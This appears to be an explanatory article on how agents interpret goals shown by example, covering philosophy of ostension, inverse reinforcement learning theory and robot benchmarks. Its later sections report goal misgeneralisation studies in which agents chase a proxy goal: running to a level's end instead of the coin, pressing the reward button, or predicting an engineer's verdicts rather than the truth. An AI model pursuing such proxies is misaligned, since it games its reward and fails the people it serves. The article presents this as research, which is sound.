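# Ambiguous goals given by example: when an agent should choose, ask or refuse

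## What does it mean for an example to have more than one possible referent?

An example has more than one possible referent when several things match what a person has shown and the person meant only some of them. The problem arises when people give tasks to an agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on someone's behalf, such as a household robot or a program that shops online. Describing a goal in words can be laborious, so people often show it by holding up a photograph, marking an object on a screen, labeling a few cases right or wrong, or doing the task once themselves. The agent then has to work out which goal they meant, and a wrong guess can be expensive. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a shopping agent can spend money in ways its user never intended. It argues that user and agent should reach common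 ground about the goal early enough to correct a misunderstanding before the agent does something irrevocable.

The principal is the person, family or firm that the agent acts for and whose meaning it has to recover. An example is whatever the principal shows to convey a goal, such as an image, a marked object, a labelled case or a demonstration.

### The blue mug

A principal shows a household robot a photograph of a blue mug and says "bring me this". The principal may want that particular mug, perhaps because it was a present, or may be happy with any blue mug, or any mug at all. In one version, the kitchen holds only a white mug and a blue bowl. In another, it holds three blue mugs, including the one in the photograph.

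A candidate is any object, property or goal consistent with everything the principal has shown. For the photograph, a goal is a candidate if the mug in the picture would satisfy it. The mug is blue, so "anything blue" is a candidate, though few people would think of it. For labelled cases, a candidate has to fit every case the principal marked as right and none they marked as wrong. The intended referent is the candidate the principal meant.

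| Candidate | White mug and blue bowl | Three blue mugs, one of them photographed |
|---|---|---|
| That very mug | Nothing fits | The photographed mug |
| Any blue mug | Nothing fits | Any of the three |
| Any mug | The white mug | Any of the three |
| Anything blue | The blue bowl | Any of the three |

Further examples can only shorten the list of candidates, provided they are accurate and all convey the same goal. If the principal added a photograph of a red mug, it would rule out "that very mug", "any blue mug" and "anything blue", but leave "any mug", "any drinking vessel" and many others. Some of the remaining candidates may be more likely than others. An agent can keep track of this with a posterior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the candidates after seeing the examples.

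### Individual, property and aspect

If there are three blue mugs on the shelf, the robot may have to work out which one the principal means. Lee, Mo and Han (2025) tested this problem in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Such models treat "my cup" as "a cup", ignoring the pattern or chipped rim that distinguishes the owner's. Lee and colleagues gave the robot about five photographs of the owner's object. A detector finds every cup in view, and each photograph counts as a vote for the cup it most resembles. The system then tints the cup with the most votes in the camera image and changes the instruction to, say, "the red cup". Without both the tint and the rewriting, the model picked among the lookalikes more or less at random.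 The voting rule selects a cup whenever the detector finds one, so if the only mug in the kitchen were white, the system would choose it even if the owner's mug was blue.

That design assumes that a photograph stands for one particular thing, whereas *Interleave-VLA* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) assumes that it stands for a kind of thing. The robot in that paper accepts instructions with pictures in place of nouns ("place this into that"), and the pictures may come from the web or be the user's own sketches. A stranger's mug on a web page is not in the user's kitchen, so its picture can only stand for a kind of thing, and the robot has to work out which property defines that kind. A pencil sketch leaves out colour, whereas a photograph includes colour, shape, size and material but doesn't show which of them matter. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for "the object that looks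 like this" and points at something with an odd shape or an unusual colour. The robot could match the shape or the colour. In both studies, the researchers decided beforehand what a picture would stand for, but a principal at home has set no such convention.

The remaining kind of ambiguity is about which aspect of the scene the principal means. Suppose the photograph shows a mug full of coffee on a small table by the armchair. The principal might want the mug itself, something put on that table, or the mug filled. "Bring me this" most naturally refers to the object, but "like this, please" does not. *That and There*, a study of how people read the gestures of robot arms, distinguishes pointing that identifies an object from pointing that identifies a location.

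Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *DeicticVLA*, distinguish three kinds of visual input. A click on the robot's camera view picks out a region in front of the robot now, a reference image shows what a target looks like, and a goal image shows the state to bring about. A clicked object can also play different roles. In "put the green tea on the tray", the bottle is the thing to move and the tray is the destination. In "put the tea next to this on the tray", a click on a bottle only helps to locate another bottle, and the robot should leave the clicked one alone. *DeicticVLA* compares four ways of feeding clicks to the model, and none of them marks these roles. Two alter the camera image in the same way for every clicked object, and two merge all the marks into a single layer. The model has to get the roles from the words or from its training. When the user only clicks, the words are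 a fixed phrase that names no task, and the researchers restrict that mode to simple jobs such as picking up and placing.

### When the ambiguity matters

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If the only mug in the kitchen is the blue one in the photograph, a robot that brings it has done the right thing under every candidate in the table. The ambiguity matters in a separating case, where two candidates call for different actions. The kitchen with the white mug and the blue bowl separates "any mug" from "anything blue", but not "that very mug" from "any blue mug", since under either of those there is nothing to bring. The shelf of three blue mugs causes less trouble, because fetching the photographed mug satisfies every candidate. The robot has a problem there only if it cannot tell that mug from the others and the principal cares which one it brings.

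Researchers on reward learning have put the same point in mathematical form. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) starts from the fact that two reward functions can produce exactly the same expert behaviour, in which case no number of demonstrations will tell them apart. The paper adds that this need not matter, as long as every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats anything one can compute from a reward function as a function of it, which allows a compact statement of the condition. Let f(R) be the behaviour that the agent would observe if the true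 reward function were R, and let g(R) be the behaviour that the agent ought then to produce. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Two possible referents, R₁ and R₂, give a separating case when they could lead to the same example (f) but call for different actions (g). Suppose a principal shows a kitchen robot a photograph of a blue mug. The principal might want any mug (R₁) or anything blue (R₂). Either wish could lead the principal to show that photograph, but the robot would have to go to a different shelf for each.

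Whether an example has more than one possible referent depends on the situations the agent will meet, because candidates that have always agreed may differ later. The essay *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes people teaching an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects there, and a second labels them by pressing a button on seeing a strawberry. "Strawberry" fits the labels, but so do "thing that comes from a strawberry farm", "thing that makes the second person think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". As long as people supply ordinary fruit, all four descriptions pick out the same objects. Once the system can make its own objects, it could produce a convincing plastic strawberry, which meets the last two descriptions but is not what anyone wanted. A small robot that ran over and pushed the button would meet only the last.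 An agent that competently pursues the wrong candidate in a new situation shows goal misgeneralisation, because its goal fitted the training data but was not the intended one.

### Wittgenstein and Quine on pointing

Philosophers met this problem first, as a problem about learning words. An ostensive definition explains a word by pointing at something. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines someone who points at two nuts and says "that is called 'two'" (§28). The learner may think "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Wittgenstein concludes that an ostensive definition "can be variously interpreted in every case". Saying "this *number* is called 'two'" often prevents the mistake, but only if the learner already understands "number" (§29). Whether the extra word is necessary depends on the circumstances and the listener. A principal who says "bring me a mug in this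 colour" includes the word "colour" for the same reason.

Watching the pointing more closely would not settle which feature the learner is being shown. Wittgenstein asks what makes pointing to a thing's shape different from pointing to its colour (§33). A person may trace the outline with a finger or screw up their eyes to blur the colour, but no such act occurs every time, and a learner who noticed it could still take the definition differently (§§34–35). Wittgenstein remarks that we use "point to the shape, not the colour" differently from "point to this book, not that one". In the case of the mugs, a steadier finger or a sharper photograph helps a robot find the right one among three, but doesn't show whether its colour matters.

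A learner's next action shows how they understood the definition. In Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, someone points to an unfamiliar instrument, says "this is a banjo", and then asks the learner to pick a banjo from a collection. A learner who picks some other stringed instrument has taken "banjo" to mean "stringed instrument". The test works only if the collection contains another stringed instrument, so the test is a separating case.

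Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist with no knowledge of the local language who finds that speakers assent to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. The word may apply to rabbits, but it may equally apply to brief stages of rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, or name the scattered whole that all rabbits make up, or the universal, rabbithood. Pointing again doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of one, at a part of one, and so on for the other candidates. A question such as "is this the same gavagai as that?" could help, but to ask it the linguist would already need the local words for sameness and number. Quine concludes, as Williams (2008) recounts in *Gavagai again*, that there is no fact of the matter about what such a word refers to.

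Quine's argument matters less than Wittgenstein's to an agent running an errand. A robot asked to fetch a gavagai will bring a rabbit whether the word means a rabbit, a rabbit stage or an undetached rabbit part, so most of Quine's candidates call for the same action. An order for two gavagais is an exception, because one rabbit would be enough if the word meant an undetached rabbit part. Wittgenstein's candidates call for different actions even in an ordinary kitchen.

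### Problems that look similar

An example with more than one possible referent differs from an ambiguous word. "Bring me the bat" has two readings because "bat" has two meanings, both listed in the dictionary. In the mug case, none of the principal's words has a double meaning. The candidates depend on what is in the picture and what is in the kitchen, so no dictionary lists them.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, distinguish an ambiguous task from a clear task with an ambiguous input. If someone asks who "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clear, but the sentence doesn't give enough information to complete it. In an ambiguous task, the instructions and examples fit more than one possible task. In the study, each test sentence has two features that could explain its label. For example, "The duck is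 in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. Given one example of each class and an instruction with the category blanked out, people scored about 50%, which is chance, except on sentences containing a negation, where they scored 100%. Perhaps "not" stands out as the thing to look for. If so, tasks that fit the examples equally well can still differ in how natural they seem.

An agent can also mistake missing information about the world for ambiguity about the goal. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, separate the two by where the missing fact is. If a label faces away from the camera, the robot can move and read it. If everything is in view and the instruction still fits two medicines, only the user can say which one they meant. In two of their nine scenarios, the requested item was outside the first camera view, and only one of the four methods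 they compared, the one that moved the camera, found it. Likewise, if the photographed mug is in the dishwasher, a robot should be able to discover that by itself, but finding the mug will not show whether the principal wanted that one in particular.

### Four responses

An agent that faces a separating case can choose one candidate and act on it, usually the one with the highest posterior probability. The robot takes the white mug to the principal because most people who ask for a mug want a drink.

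An agent can ask a clarification question, such as "does it have to be this mug?", whose answer is meant to rule out some of the candidates. The question's information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the intended referent. A question that settles which of two equally likely candidates is meant gains one bit. Looking in the dishwasher can also have an information gain, if what the robot finds there changes the probabilities. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) includes the instruction "Insert this purple block into the intended hole", given to a robot facing a left hole and a right hole, where the natural question is which hole the user means. An agent may also display its assumptions and let the user correct them. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) lists this alongside interruptions and constant user involvement, and notes that many users do not want to watch an agent work.

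Hedging means acting so that the result is acceptable under several candidates at once. Fetching the photographed mug from the shelf of three is a hedge with no downside. When no action suits every candidate, an agent can choose the one whose worst result is least bad. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do this for reward functions in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They maximise performance under the least favourable member of what they call the feasible set, the set of rewards that fit the feedback equally well. In the first kitchen, a robot might hedge by bringing both the white mug and the blue bowl, which covers two rows of the table but leaves the principal with something to return.

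The agent can also abstain from acting, either by refusing outright or by waiting for clarification. For example, the robot returns empty-handed and reports that there is no blue mug in the kitchen.

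## Why do images, marked objects and demonstrations leave the goal open?

A photograph of a mug also records the table, the lighting and anything else in view. A box drawn around a dog on a screen shows where to look but not whether the user wants that dog or every dog. Someone who fetches a mug from the kitchen makes several choices on the way, and each may have more than one explanation. Researchers who build and test agents usually resolve these ambiguities with a rule they set in advance.

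### Goal images

In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) propose a standard task for household robots and point out that a picture of the finished scene can leave things out. An object outside the frame could go anywhere else outside the frame. A picture is also hard to use to show that one thing belongs inside another, because a closed cupboard looks the same whatever it contains. One remedy is a video with camera positions that show what a single picture misses. Another is to let the robot explore the tidy kitchen before anyone cooks in it, then ask it to put everything back. Batra and colleagues suggest letting it see the kitchen in other states too, so that it can learn which details matter.

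A goal image can also contain too much. If a photograph of a laid table includes a newspaper on a chair, the newspaper may or may not be part of the goal. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a drawing would work better, since people drawing a scene can leave out what is irrelevant. It compared three robot controllers trained on the same roughly 80,000 recorded demonstrations. One took a sketch of the finished scene, one took a photograph of it, and the third, an existing system called RT-1, took a written instruction. The researchers measured how far objects ended up from their intended positions, in pixels, and counted the runs in which the robot kept picking things up and putting them down again.

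| Test (15 scenes each) | Sketch | Photograph | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 3.49 px, 6% retrying | 3.89 px, 33% | 5.43 px, 0% |
| The same, with 5–9 extra objects on the table | 4.78 px, 13% | 7.95 px, 67% | not tested |
| Ambiguous or unfamiliar wording | 4.45 px, 13% | not tested | 8.03 px, 40% |

On an uncluttered table, the photograph was nearly as accurate as the sketch, but it led to excessive retrying in a third of the runs. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute this to the controller trying to match the picture exactly. With extra objects on the table, the controller often handled the wrong one. This may be partly because the cluttered scenes were unlike those in its training, rather than because of the goal itself.

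The wording test also mixed ambiguity with other difficulties. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as "move apple near orange" with several oranges on the table. Others, such as "move left apple near orange", were clear to a person, but RT-1 had not learned to use words like "left" in this way. A third kind, such as "complete the rainbow", was even more unusual. Human raters scored the sketch controller 2.39 times as high as RT-1 for doing the right task and 2.79 times as high for putting things in the right place. Those figures pool all three kinds of instruction, so they do not show how much of the gain came from resolving ambiguity.

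When asked to stand a can upright, controllers given sketches or photographs tended to put the can in the right place but leave it lying down. A picture of an upright can is consistent with both "put the can here" and "stand the can up". RT-1, which was given the instruction in words, did stand the cans up. The error measure counted only position, so standing the cans up did not reduce RT-1's error, which was larger (7.84 pixels, against 5.08 for sketches and 4.18 for photographs).

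Omissions from a sketch are also ambiguous. If the newspaper is missing from the drawing, the principal may not care about it or may want it removed. Sundaresan and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by assuming that whatever a sketch omits is irrelevant to the task.

### Rules in navigation benchmarks

In image navigation, a robot receives a photograph and has to travel to what it shows. Earlier versions of the task used pictures taken from random points in a building, many of which showed bare walls, and the robot succeeded by reaching the spot where the camera had been. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022) changed the rule so that a photograph stands for one particular object. If the photograph shows a bed, the robot has to reach that bed, and stopping at another one counts as a failure.

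They also restricted which photographs could serve as goals. A picture had to show more than 70% of the object's observable surface, and the object had to fill enough of the frame, with a higher threshold for larger objects. A program tried camera positions all round each object, and for the average chair, 17 of 178 pictures passed. Only 3,667 of the 5,347 objects in the training set (69%) had any picture that passed, so a principal's quick phone photograph would often fail. Even with goals this clear, the baseline system reached the right object in only 5.5% of test episodes.

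Krantz and colleagues kept the surroundings in the picture because some objects, such as toilets, look so alike that only the room identifies them. But the surroundings can mislead when people move the object around. A photograph of a mug on a desk does not show whether the desk is a clue to where the mug is or just where it happened to be that day. *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments* (Barsellotti, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) therefore shows each target, such as a teddy bear or a wallet, from three angles on a neutral background.

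Barsellotti and colleagues also placed up to six other objects of the same category in the building. The best system they tested found the right object in 14.84% of episodes, and in 26.15% it stopped beside a different object of the same category. Removing these lookalikes raised its success rate to 23.13%, so they caused some of the failures, but most episodes failed even without them. Neither benchmark tests whether a robot can tell that a photograph refers to one particular object rather than any object of that kind, because the task rules specify this in advance.

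### Marked objects

Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM) outline objects that a user marks in an image. In SAM 1 and SAM 2, a box around one dog selects that dog. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model in which the same box selects every dog in the picture. The picture and the box are the same, but the convention for interpreting them has changed. SAM 3 also keeps the older convention for correcting individual outlines, with a hard switch between the two modes.

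In the mode that selects every dog, a user can add more boxes and label each one positive or negative. A negative box on a cat would rule out "any pet". The examples have to fit a single category, so the model's behaviour is undefined if a user types "fish" and then draws a box round just a tail. Carion and colleagues simulated a user who started with a phrase and then added boxes to correct the model's mistakes. Three boxes raised the model's score by 21.6 points on a 100-point scale. Boxes after the fourth added little, because more examples could not fix badly drawn outlines.

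Some ambiguity remains after the user has chosen a mode. A click on a bicycle's tyre may refer to the tyre or the whole bicycle. In a video, the first frame might show only the tyre, and the rest of the bicycle might come into view later. To handle this, SAM 3 produces three possible outlines for each object it tracks, with a confidence for each, and keeps the one with the highest confidence. The model chooses first, and the user can add clicks if it chose the wrong outline.

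Typed phrases cause a similar problem. "Mouse" may mean an animal or a computer accessory, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. Suppose half the people who labelled the training images took a phrase one way and half took it another. The model then minimises its training error by outputting both interpretations with 50% confidence, which gives the user conflicting and sometimes overlapping outlines. To prevent this, Carion and colleagues added an ambiguity module with two parallel predictors. If their errors on a training example are L₁ and L₂, the training loss is

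L = min(L₁, L₂),

so only the predictor with the smaller error learns from that example. Over time each one specialises in a different interpretation. For the phrase "large circular shape", the two learned to select different things in the same picture. A separate classifier learns to predict which of the two is more likely to be right, and the model uses that one. The module reduced overlapping outlines by 15%. The user now gets one coherent interpretation, which is an improvement if it is the one they had in mind. If it is not, they have to notice the mistake themselves.

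Ambiguity also affects how to score such a model. For part of their test set, Carion and colleagues asked three trained annotators to outline whatever they thought each phrase covered, then compared the model's output with the annotation it matched best. They also scored the annotators against each other, combining how well two people's outlines matched with whether both thought the thing was in the picture at all. The best-matching pair of the three annotators scored 76.2, and a random pair scored 55.5. Some of that gap would exist even without ambiguity, because taking the best pair also discards careless outlines. Accepting any of the three annotations is fair to the model, since none is more correct than the others. But a principal has only one interpretation in mind, so the random-pair score is a better guide to how often an agent as good as a trained annotator would match that interpretation.

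### The reward behind a demonstration

Even when the principal demonstrates the job, the agent still has to infer the reward function behind what the principal did. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrator moves between states by taking actions, and each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy produces the highest total reward, counting a reward t steps in the future at γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

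Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state. P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy, Pₐ contains those probabilities if the demonstrator took action a instead, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state. The inequality therefore means that no other action would have led, on average, to a better state than the demonstrator's action did.

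A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every action equally good and so any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell avoid this solution by picking the reward function under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives most clearly. That is a sensible convention, but nothing in the demonstration shows that this is the principal's reward function.

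Some of the other ambiguities are harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to every state's reward also makes no difference if the task never ends, as in Amin and Singh's model. But in a task that ends on success, a bonus for every step would encourage the agent to delay finishing.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a to

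R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking into the kitchen adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, and walking out again subtracts 5. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the gain. In general, the potential changes the total reward of every route from the same starting point by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour alone can determine a reward function only up to a potential of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can also vary in situations the demonstrator never reaches.

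Both of those results are about a demonstrator who usually, but not always, takes the better action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* explains why such a person reveals more about the reward than a perfect demonstrator. A perfect demonstrator shows only which actions are best, so the demonstrations fit any reward under which those same actions are best. If the demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of each mistake indicates how much worse it is than the best action. This works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern, and the paper acknowledges that real demonstrators rarely fit either model perfectly.

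### Ambiguities that appear in a new environment

Most of the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the agent will work in the same environment as the demonstrator and only has to find the best policy. It becomes a problem when the agent moves to a different environment.

Suppose a principal shows a robot how to clear the dinner table by carrying all the mugs on a tray. In this house, a mug breaks on one tray trip in ten. The principal values a safe trip at +10 and a breakage at −10, so the tray is worth 9 − 1 = 8 on average. Carrying the mugs one at a time is worth 6, because it takes longer, so the principal uses the tray. A robot could also explain this behaviour by a reward of 8 for every tray trip, whether or not a mug breaks. Both rewards give the tray the same average value, so no number of demonstrations in that house would show that the principal minds mugs breaking.

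A second house has a step in the doorway, and a mug breaks on half the trips. The tray is now worth 0 by the principal's values, so the robot should carry the mugs one at a time. The tray is still worth 8 under the other reward function, so a robot that follows it will keep breaking mugs.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves a general version of this. Changing the rewards for an action's different outcomes doesn't affect behaviour in the original environment if their average stays the same. But if those outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly could give the action any average value. With suitable rewards for a safe trip and a breakage, the tray could be worth 100 in the second house, or −100. The proof covers only which rewards fit the data, so a learning algorithm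 that favours plausible rewards might still get the mugs right.

The theorem also requires the reward to depend on an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the robot cannot shift value between outcomes in this way. Potential shaping then becomes a problem instead, because the shaping term has to use the average of Φ over the possible next states, and the gains and losses no longer cancel once the probabilities of those states change.

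Demonstrations also leave the goal open in places the demonstrator never visited. A principal who fetches a mug from the kitchen reveals little about the cellar, which could hold almost any rewards that would not have justified a trip there. A robot that starts work in the cellar therefore has almost no evidence of what the principal wants there.

Amin and Singh give an example in which the demonstrator has visited the place in question. In a small maze, someone always takes a shortest path to a square x. They may value only x, or they may also value a square y, though less than x, and pass through it when it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show which is true. If x is now at least 11 steps away and y at most four, a person who goes to y must value it, and the choice also gives some idea of how much.

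### Demonstrating in several environments

Amin and Singh asked how much an observer could learn by choosing the environments. If the observer can design any environment over the same states, the number of environments needed to identify the reward function grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer still cannot determine the units or the constant described above, and the result assumes that the demonstrator is not indifferent to everything.

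In the first stage of the method, the observer pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the demonstrator can stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. The demonstrator's choice shows which they prefer. One environment tests every pair at once, and the preferred states go through to the next round until only the best is left. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. In the second stage, the demonstrator chooses between staying in one of the other states and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. The observer raises α after the demonstrator accepts the gamble and lowers it after they refuse. The α at which the demonstrator is indifferent gives the value of the state. For 1,000 states, this takes about ten environments to find the best, ten to find the worst and seven to place all the others to within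 0.01.

Nobody can rebuild a home like that, and Amin and Singh call the assumption unrealistic. They also tested a more limited observer who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the others nothing. With a single maze, even the best method got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, even if the demonstrator's behaviour is the least informative the observer could expect. They prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

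Which environment is used for teaching can matter more than how many are used. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that contain the same kinds of square in different layouts. Teaching in the first gives a reward function that works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves some ambiguity, so the agent can fail when it moves to the first. The results differ because the layouts allow different comparisons between routes. If every route to the kitchen crosses the carpet, a demonstration cannot show whether the principal minds a robot on the carpet, but it could if there were also a way round.

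Asking for another kind of feedback in the same house may help less than getting feedback in other houses. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most kinds of data about a reward have similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same, so data from several environments are a more promising way to reduce them.

These results assume that the demonstrator is doing the job rather than teaching, and has every relevant feature in mind. A demonstrator who meant to teach the robot might deliberately walk around the carpet even when that took longer. If the demonstrator had never thought about the carpet, demonstrations in any house would reveal nothing about it.

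## What do trained agents do when several candidates match?

An agent trained only to act will usually choose one candidate and give no sign that there were others, because it can output only actions and has no way to report doubt. Its training rewards it for reaching a goal or copying a demonstrator, and any candidate that fits the training data scores equally well. The choice depends partly on chance and partly on the agent's inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and a training method to pick up some patterns more readily than others.

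### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's network so that it collects more reward. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same moves. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

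Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. Even agents that had never encountered a displaced coin in training missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

"Go to the right-hand end" turned out to cover at least two candidate goals, "go right" and "go to the wall", which had matched throughout training. The agent was trained using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The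 critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had therefore learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

Agents can also keep following a candidate goal that the training data contradict. The same researchers trained agents in a maze game with cheese always in the top right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

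### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. It occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different one. A system is capable of achieving a goal if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do so well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already achieves that goal well without such help. The system need not represent a goal internally or want anything. Langosco and colleagues' definition covers only reinforcement learning. It requires behaviour that looks goal-directed but earns little reward, and does not require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal.

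In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. During training, a partner that visits the spheres in the right order sometimes accompanies the agent, which learns to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its penalties, so it had evidence that following the partner no longer meant visiting the spheres in the right order, but it kept following.

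An agent taught by example to ask questions can also learn to ask when it doesn't need to. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown values, which the model asked for before answering. Gopher then handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher is several generations old, and Shah and colleagues say they designed many of the cases in their paper to produce this kind of failure, so those cases are a poor guide to how common it is. But anyone who uses examples to teach an agent to ask questions should include some in which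 it doesn't need to ask.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the problem. It calls training ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training environment. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in those environments, and that in some new environment, an agent pursuing the second goal performs very badly on the first. Then the method may produce an agent that pursues the second goal there. As in the strawberry example, an agent trained on an engineer's verdicts about code may learn to predict the verdicts rather than the truth, and the two differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to spot.

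The proof shows only that this can happen. Real training methods favour some candidates over others, and several experiments have tested which.

### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues also tested two candidate goals that differed in appearance rather than position. They trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so "find the yellow thing" and "find the line" both matched the training. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent took the gem in 89% of runs (n = 102), excluding runs where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, since nothing in the training favoured either goal.

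The result seems to show that such agents prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why, and found a narrower explanation. They first identified flaws in the original objects. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes with no dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.

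In a follow-up study, researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Each agent played the same 1,000 test mazes, which contained a yellow gem and a line of a different colour. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem.

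The explanation seems to lie in how the agents receive colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either of those channels. Against a black background, the test objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
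| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem. Given the gem and a green line, it sees two equally bright objects that differ only in shape, and tends to take the line. The first choice looks like a preference for colour and the second like a preference for shape, but the agent uses the same channel in both. Which channel it learned to use is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. The 89% therefore applies only to one pair of objects and does not show that agents generally care more about colour.

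Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by offering agents a red line and a green line on black backgrounds. Roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each colour, and many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent favoured the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the line's shape and also favoured green.

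They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which shows up in all three channels, and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated competently. A developer who tested 50 of the agents would have had about a one in ten chance of including it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may have been too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about shape, and they expect more complex agents to have real preferences between shape and color.

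### How earlier training affects the choice

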